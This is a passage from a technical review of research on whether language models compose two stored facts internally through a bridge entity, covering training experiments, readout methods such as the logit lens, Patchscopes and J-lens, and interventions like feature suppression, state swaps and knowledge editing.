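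The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The single-hop models stored about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of two, and the two-hop results followed curves that the simple theory doesn't predict. Probes (readouts trained to find the bridge entity) also failed to distinguish the models that composed from those that memorised.

A test with unfamiliar questions supports the two-copy account more directly. The researchers left parts of the two-hop questions out of training in seven ways, while every fact still appeared as a single-hop question. The models could answer new combinations of familiar hops, but they failed if "Bob's boss" had never appeared as a first hop or if a particular person's employer had never appeared as a second hop.

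Johnston and colleagues also found training conditions that kept small models memorising instead of composing. They reduced the number of relations from 17 to four and kept ten two-hop questions in the training data for every single-hop question. With fewer different two-hop questions, each came up more often, and improving on one of them reduced the model's overall error 2.5 times as much as improving on a single-hop question. The models therefore memorised two-hop answers until they ran out of capacity. To compose, they would first have had to learn the single facts, which meant forgetting some of those answers to make room. They never did this, even though composition would have let the same models do much better. They ended up with some of the two-hop answers and almost none of the single facts, the pattern that researchers treat as a sign of a shortcut.

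### The hop that needs practice

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026) examines the two hops separately. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts in an artificial world and on two-hop examples made from only some of them. They then tested it on questions where both facts, only the first, only the second, or neither had appeared in the two-hop examples.

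Accuracy on new questions eventually reached 100% when both facts were practised. It also improved when only the second fact was practised, though later in training. When the second fact was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance, whether or not the first was practised.

This conflicts with the results of Johnston and colleagues, whose models also failed on unpractised first hops. One possible reason is that their models were near the limit of their capacity, but neither study tests that.

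The researchers argue that learning a single fact doesn't train the upper layers to look it up. The model has already found the answer to a single-hop question by the middle of the network, so the upper layers only pass it on. In a two-hop question, they receive the bridge entity instead and must look up a fact about it, which they have never learned to do for an unpractised fact.

The same pattern would explain the mixed experiment by Balesni and colleagues. In all 17 of their sets, the invented fact came first and the natural fact second. Ordinary text probably gives models a lot of practice using natural facts as second hops, as when an article mentions "the creator of the language" without naming Scala. Nobody has checked how much of this practice Llama had, so the explanation is only plausible.

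In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026), Karmim, Marti and colleagues tested whether extra training text could give a model practice in combining facts. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch. For one group of people, the training text also combined facts, for instance by giving the birthday of somebody's friend. The other group appeared only in plain biographies. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and the second group.

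They tried nine kinds of extra text. With the best kind, the model correctly answered 83% of two-hop questions about the remaining quarter of the first group but only 1% of those about the second. It also answered 83% of the single-hop questions about the second group, so it had learned most of those facts. Without extra text, models with up to 774 million parameters also answered 1% of the two-hop questions about the second group.

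Accuracy for the first group depended heavily on the form of the extra text. Sentences that named the friend as well as the friend's birthday left it at 8%, no better than without extra text. Sentences that left the friend unnamed raised it to 62%, and the same information in a structured data format raised it to 79%. Training on chains that name the bridge entity apparently did not teach the model to answer without writing out the chain.

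The 83% may not reflect composition either. The extra text combined facts about the same people who appeared in the test questions, so the model could have learned some of the answers as direct links. Karmim and colleagues think that the model learned associations for particular people rather than a reusable way of composing facts. They also trained only one model for each kind of text, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

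### Ways to restore composition

If the upper layers lack training on some single facts, one remedy is to train them on those facts directly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* did this by retraining only the upper layers, with the facts presented as internal representations instead of words. Accuracy rose substantially on the combinations that had failed. A simpler remedy was to loop the network, so that the same four layers ran twice. A looped model doesn't need a second copy of the facts, and it succeeded on all four combinations.

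Other work tries to bring the two roles of the bridge entity together. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tracked bridge entities during training and found that their representations in different questions become more alike as latent composition emerges. In *Identity Bridge* (September 2025), Lin, Chen and Xu encouraged something similar by training a model on single facts and on the simple task of repeating the bridge entity. For the invented couple, the model would be given "Hay" and trained to answer "Hay".

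Two-hop questions appeared only in testing, not in the training data. Models that had failed completely without the repetition task did well with it, as long as each head entity led to only one possible answer. Accuracy fell as the number of possible answers grew. The most successful variant, which began training from unusually small random values, remained more accurate than picking at random among a head entity's possible answers.

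The repetition task works by linking "Hay" as an output to "Hay" as an input. The model has learned to go from Russ to Hay as an output, and from Hay as an input to Showing. Once the two representations of Hay are alike, Russ also leads towards Showing. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that the repetition task is necessary in a simplified setting, because without it the representations of the head and bridge entities remain almost unrelated.

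It's debatable whether this is composition. Lin and colleagues also analyse a simplified model that adds up the contributions of all the words in a question in one step, so it can't do one lookup and then another. It gets the right answer because Russ has come to resemble Hay. In effect, the model has combined two separate facts into a direct association from Russ to Showing. Using invented facts rules out associations from earlier training, but the model can still form one while learning the facts.

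Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that controlled studies also often train a model to predict only the answer, whereas real language models learn by predicting every token. Many tokens are unpredictable. For example, the word after "the mother of Ann's" could be any relation that Ann has.

Zhang and Chen built two artificial worlds of 500 entities each. The training data contained all 10,000 single facts from both worlds but two-hop sentences from only the first. The test was 2,000 two-hop questions about the second. A standard transformer, a looped one and a more elaborate looped design never got more than 1.2% right. Zhang and Chen suggest that looping alone needs a higher ratio of two-hop sentences to single facts than they used. Their ratio was two or four, while a successful experiment by Wang and colleagues with shared layers used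 12.6.

Zhang and Chen then designed a looped model that converts the bridge entity back into an ordinary input word before the second loop, much as if the model had written it down. When trained to predict only the answer, the best version reached 99% accuracy on the second world. When trained to predict every token, the model's accuracy peaked at 78% on average and fell to 49% by the end of training. The model could still recall both facts and usually found the bridge entity, but the second hop had deteriorated. When they removed the effects of chance in which sentences the training data contained, the peak rose to 93%, but accuracy still declined afterward, and they can't fully explain why.

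Another of their tests supports the idea that the form of the bridge entity matters. When they passed it to the second loop as an internal state instead of an input word, accuracy was about 2%, even though the model had found the right bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions.

### From invented facts to natural ones

Some evidence suggests that models store invented facts much as they store natural ones. The fine-tuned models could use their new facts in written reasoning, so they hadn't merely memorised sentences. Balesni and colleagues also point to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Researchers have observed it with facts from both pretraining and fine-tuning.

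A model may recall a fact yet be unable to do much else with it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes models that memorised invented biographies almost perfectly but could not answer questions about people for whom the training data included no questions. In one test, this happened even after each person had appeared in the training data 1,350 times. Varying the text of the biographies made the facts usable, so varied training text can matter more than repetition.

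*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) draws a similar distinction between "active" facts, which help a model infer new ones, and "inert" facts, which it can only recall. How easily a simple linear readout could find a fact before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact was active than how well the model could recall it. Two facts that a model recalls equally well may therefore differ in how easily it can compose them, and a single-hop test would not detect the difference.

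Natural bridge entities also appear in far more training contexts than invented ones. Pretraining text refers to Texas many times, sometimes by name and sometimes by description, while Hay appeared in two single facts and at most one two-hop fact. Names such as Hay and Showing are also ordinary English words, chosen because each is a single token for Llama, and their usual meanings might interfere. Lin and colleagues argue that pretraining gives models something like the repetition task for natural entities, since text often restates what it has just mentioned. This would help explain why Scala worked as a bridge entity when Hay did not.

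The small models are therefore better evidence about what makes composition difficult than about how often large models succeed at it. Karmim and colleagues argue that model size is irrelevant to their result because extra parameters can't replace missing practice. But they acknowledge that related facts in the same long document might provide that practice, a possibility they couldn't test with their biographies.

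If a model's success depends on practice using a fact as the second hop, this could also explain part of the gap between countries and years in SOCRATES. Text often mentions the capital or language of someone's home country, but seldom mentions who hosted the Olympics in the year they were born. Researchers could test this explanation by adding invented facts to a large model's pretraining text and varying how often each appears as a second hop, but none of these studies did so.

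## Reading the intermediate entity from a model's internal states

A model that can compose two facts may still take a shortcut on a particular question. To find out whether it did, researchers can record the residual stream while the model processes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and look for Texas in it. They need a readout to turn each recorded state into words.

### The logit lens and Patchscopes

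The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. At the end of a forward pass, a model rescales the last layer's state and compares it with a stored direction for every token in its vocabulary, giving higher probability to tokens that match better. The logit lens applies this step to a state from an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. If "Texas" ranks near the top, the state probably contains information about Texas.

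The method can miss information because earlier layers may store it in a different format from the last layer. It also reads only one token at a time, so researchers looking for Stevie Wonder have to look for "Stevie", which could equally refer to Stevie Nicks. And because the method treats a state as a prediction of the next word, a high rank for "Texas" at the position of "Dallas" might only reflect how often "Texas" follows "Dallas" in ordinary text.

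Patchscopes, a 2024 method, has the model describe the state in a sentence. Researchers copy a state from one forward pass and insert it into another pass on a different prompt. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used a prompt that lists three names, each with a short description, followed by a placeholder "x". They replaced the model's state at "x" with the copied state and let the model continue writing. If the model named and described John Lennon, they took the copied state to encode him.

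This readout can produce a full name, and it can find entities in early layers that the logit lens would miss. But the inserted state passes through more layers before the model writes anything, and those layers might retrieve something the state did not contain. For example, a state that encodes only the song "Imagine" could lead the model to mention John Lennon. Biran and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a model that can extract a name from a state in one prompt can probably do so when it answers the question. *Layer-Order Inversion* also warns that states from early layers can produce random text. Such text often mentions well-known countries and cities, which may match the bridge entity by coincidence.

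### Testing each hop separately

The first large search for bridge entities inside a model appeared in February 2024, some months before SOCRATES. Yang and colleagues built TwoHopFact, a set of 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types, from the public database Wikidata. They tested versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and calculated an entity recall score at every layer:

recall at layer l = log softmax(LayerNorm(x_l) W_U), taken at the first token of e2

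Here x_l is the state after layer l, at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge entity. LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U contains the direction for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For "the singer of 'Superstition'", the recall score is the log probability that the logit lens gives to "Stevie".

To test the first hop, they compared this score with the score for the same name in two altered prompts. One changed the song, to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other changed the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". If the model identifies the singer, the score for Stevie Wonder should be higher in the original prompt. Changing the relation is the better check against a simple association between the song title and the singer, because the title appears in both prompts.

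For the second hop, they tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder would make the model treat the question more like a question about him. They compared its predictions for "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", using a consistency score:

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

p2 and p1 are the model's probabilities for the next token after the two-hop and one-hop prompts, and H is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts the other. The score is higher when the two sets are more alike. Yang and colleagues then calculated whether a tiny change to the state, in the direction that most increases recall of Stevie Wonder, would raise the consistency score. This test doesn't require the model to know who his mother is, only to respond similarly to both prompts.

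At the best layer for each test, these were the shares of prompts that showed the expected effect:

| Test | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with a different head entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The evidence for the first hop grew with model size, but the evidence for the second did not. The evidence also varied greatly by type of question. In the largest model, 38 of the 52 types showed the first-hop effect in more than 80% of prompts when the relation changed, where chance would give 50%. Only five types exceeded 80% for the second hop. Questions about the president of the country with a particular national anthem showed strong evidence of both hops at every model size.

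These percentages measure how often an effect goes in the expected direction, however small it is. The 71% for the smallest model comes from its last layer. A middle token's state at that layer can't affect later tokens, so the model could not have used it for the second hop.

In the smallest model, up to 46% of prompts passed both tests when the comparison changed the head entity, and 38% when it changed the relation, against 25% by chance. If the two tests were independent, the separate pass rates would multiply to about 45% and 40%. This comparison is rough because the best layers differ, but it gives no sign that prompts with a successful first hop were more likely to have a successful second one. Yang and colleagues examined only one narrow pathway, through one layer at a time, and say their results may underestimate how often models compose.

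### A first hop that comes too late

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to find where in the network each hop happens. They built 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed prompts that the model could complete correctly without the song title or without "the performer of". They compared two groups of the remaining prompts. In the first, the model completed both the two-hop prompt and the first hop correctly. In the second, it completed each hop correctly on its own but got the two-hop answer wrong.

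They looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the head entity, here "Imagine". They took the state from each layer, inserted it into every layer of the second pass, generated three continuations each time, and counted a success if any continuation named the bridge entity.

| Model (layers) | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | Average first layer, right answers | Average first layer, wrong answers |
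|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The answer entity became readable in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, for example, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 9 and the answer around layer 13 or 14, which is the order the compositional route requires.

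Biran and colleagues suggest that many of the failures occur because the first hop finishes too late for the remaining layers to supply the second fact. The average layer at which each model resolved the bridge entity gives this explanation only mixed support. Three models resolved it at least one layer later when they failed, but one showed almost no difference and two resolved it slightly earlier.

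They tested the idea more directly with an intervention called back-patching, which takes a state from a later layer and puts it into an earlier layer at the same position in the same prompt. The model then continues from the earlier layer, so the state goes through some layers a second time, much as in looping. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer, so the model already contained the information it needed for many of these questions.

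The 66% is a best case because it depends on choosing the layers that work for each question. A 32-layer model has 496 ways to move a state from a later layer to an earlier one, and some of them might produce the right answer by luck. *Layer-Order Inversion* also suggests that back-patching may help early layers recall the answer itself, rather than give the model more layers in which to use a bridge entity it identified late.

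Patchscopes read the right answer from the end of the prompt in 33% to 65% of the cases where the model answered incorrectly. A name can evidently be readable without determining the model's answer. In 25% to 54% of the cases where the model answered correctly, Patchscopes could not read the bridge entity at the head entity. The model may have taken a shortcut that the filter didn't catch, or Patchscopes may have missed the bridge entity.

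### Tasks with and without a readable intermediate

Khandelwal and Pavlick asked whether readable intermediates are more common in some tasks than others. Nine of their 18 tasks concern facts, such as the capital of a landmark's country or the head of the company that makes a product. Three involve giving the antonym of an English word in Spanish, German or French. Four involve arithmetic, such as adding 100 and doubling the result. The last two are reversing a shortened word and naming a colour after rotating its hue.

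Their prompts give example inputs and outputs without stating the relations. The earlier studies used wording such as "the mother of the singer of", which spells out the two hops and might encourage a model to compose. The results from prompts without stated relations therefore may not apply to questions in ordinary language.

The compositionality gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 ranged from 20% to 100% across these tasks. A model that knew both hops more often was no more likely to succeed at the whole task. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared model sizes on a smaller set of four tasks. On these, the gap for the OLMo 2 models fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion, with a similar drop for Llama 3. The gap fell faster with size when the prompts also included an instruction that named the steps.

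To look for intermediates, they applied the logit lens at every layer and at every token from the input to the end of the prompt. They scored each intermediate by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if it is the top word, ½ if it is second, and so on, and took the highest score across all layers and tokens. They analysed only questions where the model answered correctly and also answered each hop correctly on its own, and only the 12 tasks with at least ten such questions.

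The clearest contrast was between giving a word's antonym in Spanish and giving the birth year of a film's director, two tasks with the same formal structure. The intermediate was readable in nearly every antonym example and in almost none of the film examples. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", for instance, the word "authentic" became readable in its internal states partway through the computation.

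Over all tasks, 82% of examples scored either at least 0.5, meaning the intermediate entity ranked in the top two words, or below 0.1, meaning it ranked outside the top ten. The four other models tested showed the same two-peaked pattern, which suggests that models have two distinct ways of processing these tasks. However, the scale exaggerates the split, because the scores between the two peaks cover only ranks three to ten in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

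Across tasks, the readability of the intermediate entity was only weakly related to accuracy, accounting for 22% of the variation (r-squared = 0.22). The intermediate was also often readable when the model answered incorrectly. A readable intermediate therefore appears to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to do well on a task.

Embedding geometry was a better predictor of how readable the intermediate was. A model starts by turning each input token into a vector, called its embedding, and ends by comparing its state with the output direction for each token. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether one fixed shift could take every input in a task close to the output direction for its answer. For films, this would mean adding the same vector to any title's embedding to get close to the output direction for its director's birth year. They fitted the shift on 100 examples and tested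 it on the rest. The better the shift worked for a task, the less readable the intermediate was, with an r-squared of 0.65 and an average of 0.66 over all five models.

They interpret this to mean that pretraining can turn a composed relation into a single learned step, which would be the more general kind of shortcut. But the correlation is based on only 12 tasks, and it fell to 0.30 when they repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes. The answers within some tasks are also more alike than within others, so birth years may be easier to reach with one fixed shift than foreign adjectives, whatever route the model takes.

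### Whether the readable intermediates affect the answer

In an appendix, Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the model uses the intermediates they could read. They took a state from one task and inserted it into another with the same first hop but a different second hop. For example, they could record the state in which an antonym was most readable while the model was finding a word's antonym and translating it into German, then insert that state while the model was processing a different word in the Spanish version of the task. If the state carries the antonym, the model should start translating that antonym into Spanish.

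The results for the antonym tasks partly matched this prediction. The insertion almost completely disrupted the original Spanish answer, whose score fell by 0.95 on average. The score for the new antonym in Spanish rose by 0.20, although this word was not the answer in either original run. This is good evidence that the state contained the antonym and that the model could use it for the second hop. The score for the new antonym in German also rose, by 0.24, so the state seems to have contained some information about the German task too.

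Effects were smaller for tasks about a company's headquarters or chief executive, but within those tasks they were larger when the company was readable. In the arithmetic tasks, the inserted state may have contained only the other run's final answer. The test requires two tasks with the same first hop. Only one task in the set goes through a film's director, so the test can't confirm or rule out a hidden director in the film examples.

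### When the answer appears before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* challenges the idea that models resolve hops one after another through the layers. It applies Patchscopes to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B. It examines questions with two to four hops from the MQuAKE dataset for which the models correctly answered both the full question and each hop on its own.

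For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity became readable at the head entity from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer became readable at the end of the question from layer 10.1. This agrees with Biran and colleagues. For four-hop questions, the answer became readable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Information can't move back to an earlier layer, so a bridge entity that first forms at layer 5 or 6 can't have produced an answer already present at layer 4.

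The paper reports no inversion on average for two-hop questions, but the answer still came before the intermediate entity in 37% of the 258 two-hop questions for which both were readable in Llama 3. The proportion was 46% for three-hop questions and 70% for four-hop questions.

To explain this, the researchers suggest that a model recalls many possibly relevant facts at once. The words of a question would make some answers likely before the model has identified every bridge entity, and attention in later layers would then select among the recalled facts. Separate hops in sequence would be only the most common pattern. To test whether the early recall matters, the researchers took states from a run with a distorted head entity and inserted them one at a time into a normal run. In GPT-J, inserting them in the early layers at the end of the question lowered the probability of the right answer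 more than inserting them at the head entity's position did. In Llama 3, the same change had much less effect than inserting them at the head entity's position, so early recall seems less important in the stronger model.

There are reasons to be cautious about the reversed order. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity appeared before the answer on average, even for four hops. In Llama 3, the reversal remained after the researchers discarded the 90% of Patchscopes outputs least similar to the question, but the difference fell from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. The first layer where an entity becomes readable is also an unstable measure, because one lucky guess in an early layer can change it. If a readout detects the bridge entity only some layers after it forms, the answer may wrongly appear to come first.

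### Texas before the logit lens can find it

Experiments with another readout, the J-lens, show how large such a delay can be. Its name is short for Jacobian lens, and it comes from a paper from Anthropic, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes to an input alter an output. For each layer, researchers measure how small changes to the state there alter the state at the top of the network, and average the result over many prompts. They multiply a recorded state by this average before they turn it into words:

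logit lens score for a word = u · norm(h)

J-lens score for a word = u · norm(J h)

In these formulas, h is the recorded state, u is the word's output direction, norm is the model's final rescaling step, and J is the average Jacobian for that layer. The logit lens treats h as if it were the final layer's output, while the J-lens estimates what the remaining layers would usually turn h into.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, compared the J-lens and the logit lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. They used the sentence about Dallas and similar ones for 46 American cities and 51 cities elsewhere, and analysed only those the model completed correctly, 25 for American cities and 30 for the others. At the American city's name, the state was among the top five words from about layer 7 with the J-lens and about layer 22 with the logit lens. For the other cities, the country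 became readable at layer 15 with the J-lens and layer 24 with the logit lens. A wrong state, used as a control for the American cities, never entered the top five at the city's name with either lens.

They then tested whether the model used what they had read. In their swap test, they removed the part of the state that matched "Texas" and added a corresponding part for "California":

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

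The vectors d_old and d_new are the directions for the two names, and s sets the strength of the replacement, here four times the amount removed. Making this change at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. Similar swaps produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of American cities, and the new country's capital in 98% of pairs elsewhere. Random changes never did so. Swaps along the logit lens's directions succeeded in only 38% and 25% of cases.

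At layer 21, the model could use Texas to find the answer, although the logit lens typically could not yet detect Texas at that position. A researcher who applied the logit lens only to earlier layers would have seen no bridge entity and might have concluded that the model had taken a shortcut.

The order in which names become readable at one position can be misleading about how the model reaches its answer. For cities outside the United States, the capital was readable at the end of the sentence at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as it would be if the model linked city to capital directly. But swapping the country at the city's name almost always changed the answer, which suggests that the model used the country.

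The model also did not always use information that could be read from its internal states. From layer 23, Texas was readable at the last word of the sentence as well as at "Dallas". Replacing one state with another at the last word, such as Texas with California, produced the new state's capital in at most 8% of American cases. In the Dallas example the model answered "California", so the replacement changed the word it produced but did not affect the lookup of the capital.

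The J-lens works well for names but poorly for words with many meanings, probably because averaging over contexts removes whatever depends on the context. In the antonym task, "comfortable" did not enter the J-lens's top five at its own position until layer 23, and swaps along J-lens directions almost always failed. Copying the entire state for a different word succeeded 80% of the time, so the state did contain the information. The J-lens's advantage may also depend on the model or the task. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested both lenses on sums of two recalled numbers in DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. They found the numbers and their sum at the same layers and positions with either lens, and the lenses' accuracies were within two percentage points.

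Zahedi and colleagues also looked for final answers before the model had written any reasoning. They asked Gemma to think step by step about questions such as the currency of the country where a celebrity was born. The correct answer was the top word somewhere in the question for 39% of the 44 questions Gemma answered correctly when read with the logit lens, and for 43% with the J-lens. A plausible wrong answer was the top word in at most 5%. Gemma had apparently found many answers before it wrote any reasoning, but the researchers did not change those early answers to see whether the final ones depended on them.

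### What a readout permits one to conclude

If Texas is readable at "Dallas" and other states are not, the model has probably retrieved some information about Texas, which supports the first half of the compositional route. The reading can support the second half only if it comes from a layer and position that could still influence the answer. Even then, the model might not use that information, or might use a shortcut at the same time. To test whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, researchers have to change the entity and see whether the answer changes with it, as the swap test does.

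If Texas is not readable, one can conclude only that this readout did not find it in the states examined. How strongly that suggests a shortcut depends on how often the readout misses a bridge entity that the model uses. Suppose a model composes 80 of 100 correct answers and reaches the other 20 by shortcuts. A readout that detects 60% of the bridge entities in use, and never reports one falsely, would find 48. Of the 52 answers without a readable bridge entity, 20 (38%) would be shortcuts. If it detected 95% instead, 24 answers would have no readable bridge entity, and 20 of those (83%) would be shortcuts.

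Nobody knows the true detection rate for most tasks. Researchers could estimate it on questions where an intervention has already shown that the model uses the bridge entity. The same problem affects methods such as NeuroFaith, which compares a model's explanation with its internal states. If the method fails to detect the bridge entity, an accurate explanation can look false.

The film example is stronger than a typical negative result because Khandelwal and Pavlick searched every layer and found broadly similar patterns with Patchscopes. They would have counted the director even if the name could be read only in late layers, as Texas was. But with both methods they looked for only the first token of the director's name, and they had no film task in which the model was known to use the director. A useful check would be to ask the model another question about the same directors, such as who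 their spouses are, and confirm by intervention that it identifies the director on the way to the answer. If Scorsese could be read out there but not in the birth-year task, a shortcut would be a much more convincing explanation.

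## Changing the intermediate fact and watching the answer

Researchers can sometimes read "Texas" from a model's internal activations even when the model doesn't use it to answer. To test whether the model uses it, they change the internal representation of the bridge entity without changing the question. If the answer changes to match the new entity, it depended on the bridge entity. If the model still answers "Austin", it may not have used the state, though several other explanations are possible.

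Researchers can change the bridge entity in two ways. They can alter an internal state at a chosen layer and position during a single forward pass, as in the experiment that replaced Texas with California in Gemma 3 4B. Or they can edit the stored fact, adjusting the model's parameters so that it places Dallas in California in answer to any question. The edit is permanent, and the model has to retrieve California by itself when it reads the two-hop question. Editing therefore tests both hops, but it can fail at more points.

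### Suppressing and doubling the bridge entity

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on 100 questions about capitals. The intermediate fact was a US state in half of the questions, such as "The capital of the state containing Los Angeles is", and a country other than the US in the other half.

For each question, they built an attribution graph, a map of the internal components that contributed to an output and how they influenced one another. The components were features from transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's MLPs but activate only a few units at a time, which makes each unit easier to interpret. They kept only the 40 to 80 most influential features in each graph.

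Several features can represent the same thing, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini sort them into groups. GPT-5 mini first described each feature based on five passages that activate the feature and the words the feature makes more or less likely. It then named groups among the 50 most influential features, assigned any remaining features to groups, and merged or dropped groups that didn't help explain the answer. The researchers told it to keep features that represent Texas separate from features that push the model being studied to say "Texas".

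This procedure found a group for the right state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two others, the relevant features were present but GPT-5 mini had not grouped them, and in the last, none of the features kept were relevant. GPT-5 mini was given the question, which might have encouraged it to find a "Texas" group, but it was told to name groups only from the feature descriptions. The researchers also removed false matches by hand.

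Patel and colleagues then set the features in each group to zero and, in a separate test, doubled them. Zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling raised it, both on questions the model had got right and on those it had got wrong. They plot the effect for each question but do not report an average, so its typical size is unclear.

The doubling result is more informative than the zeroing result, because zeroing features could lower the answer's probability through general damage, but such damage would seldom make the right answer more likely. The effect on wrong answers also suggests that the model had often identified the right state or country but made too little use of it.

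Whether researchers find a bridge entity can depend on how they divide the model into components. When Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis with the model's own neurons (the units of its MLPs), GPT-5 mini could group only 22% of them, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. For the question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons.

### How much the answer changes

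Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the Dallas question itself on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked out 23 influential neurons by hand, sorted them into six groups, and multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the two neurons in the "Texas" group made the model answer with capitals of other states. Changing the six neurons in the "state" group did not alter the top answer.

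Varying a single "say a capital" neuron could also switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. The state's name was apparently available inside the model, and the neuron helped turn it into the name of a capital.

In a follow-up that automated the grouping, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, sorted the neurons into 64 clusters and set them to zero one cluster at a time:

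| Cluster set to zero | Effect on the Dallas answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin has a probability of 96.5% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin falls to 52.7% and Oklahoma rises to 22.1% |
| "Capital city" | Texas becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| Neurons that work against southern capitals | Austin rises to 98.4% |

"Oklahoma" is presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state. With less information about Texas, the model still tends to give a state capital but is less certain which state to use. Without the "capital city" cluster, it answers with the state itself. We would expect both changes if the model uses the compositional route.

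The 44-percentage-point drop in Austin's probability is not a reliable measure of how much this route contributed. The cluster's label combines Dallas with Texas, so setting the cluster to zero may also have weakened the head entity, which both routes need. Other clusters may have carried some information about Texas. Most of them had little effect when removed alone, which could mean that they did nothing or that others did the same work.

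Replacing a bridge entity allows a more specific prediction about the answer than suppressing it does. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) made replacements at the last token of the question. For example, when the question asked for the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, they replaced France with China and checked whether the model answered "renminbi". The answer changed as predicted in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Replacing the second relation, such as "official currency" with "capital", changed the answer as predicted in 56% and 55% of cases, respectively.

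These success rates are high for a position where the swaps in Gemma 3 4B hardly ever worked, but both the models and the methods differ. The Gemma swap changed only the part of the internal state that matched a name, whereas Yao and colleagues used Patchscopes, which copies the whole state. A copied state may contain more than the country. If it came from a question about China's currency, for example, it could already contain "renminbi".

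### Editing a fact and keeping the old answer

In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) used edits to look for shortcuts. Suppose a model has learned that Japan will host the next Olympic Games, and researchers edit the host to France. If the model finds the host country first and then its continent, its answer for the host continent should change from Asia to Europe. But if the model has learned a direct association between the next Games and Asia, editing the country may leave that association intact.

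Ju and colleagues used 3,000 questions from MQuAKE, a dataset designed for testing edits. The questions were split equally among two, three and four hops. They edited facts in GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with three methods. ROME changes the weights of one MLP, MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and MEND uses a separately trained network to compute the change. After each edit, they asked about each hop separately and then asked the full question in three wordings, without written reasoning.

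They counted a failure as a shortcut if the model answered all the single-hop questions correctly but still gave the old answer to the full question. They also counted how often the head and answer entities appeared together in Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs appeared together at least once. Fanta and Atlanta, where Fanta's manufacturer has its headquarters, appeared together 25,834 times. Jerry Rivers never appeared with Donald Trump, who was then the answer to a question about the head of state of Rivers's country.

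The old answer was more common among pairs that appeared together more than ten times. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of the three wordings produced the old or new answer. The "erasing" columns give results from a further experiment on the frequent pairs.

| Model and method | Old answer, all pairs | Old answer, frequent pairs | Old answer after erasing | New answer, frequent pairs | New answer after erasing |
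|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 19% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 15% | 19% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 19% | 26% | 22% | 13% | 14% |
| Llama 2, MEND | 21% | 31% | 21% | 25% | 24% |
| Llama 2, ROME | 24% | 32% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 22% | 29% | 22% | 17% | 20% |

Ju and colleagues attribute about 20% of failures to shortcuts. However, the figures in their table are shares of all the edited questions, not of failures, and a question counts if any one of its three wordings produces the old answer. All three wordings produced the old answer for only 9% to 12% of questions. Much more often, for 39% to 58% of questions, at least one wording produced a different wrong answer.

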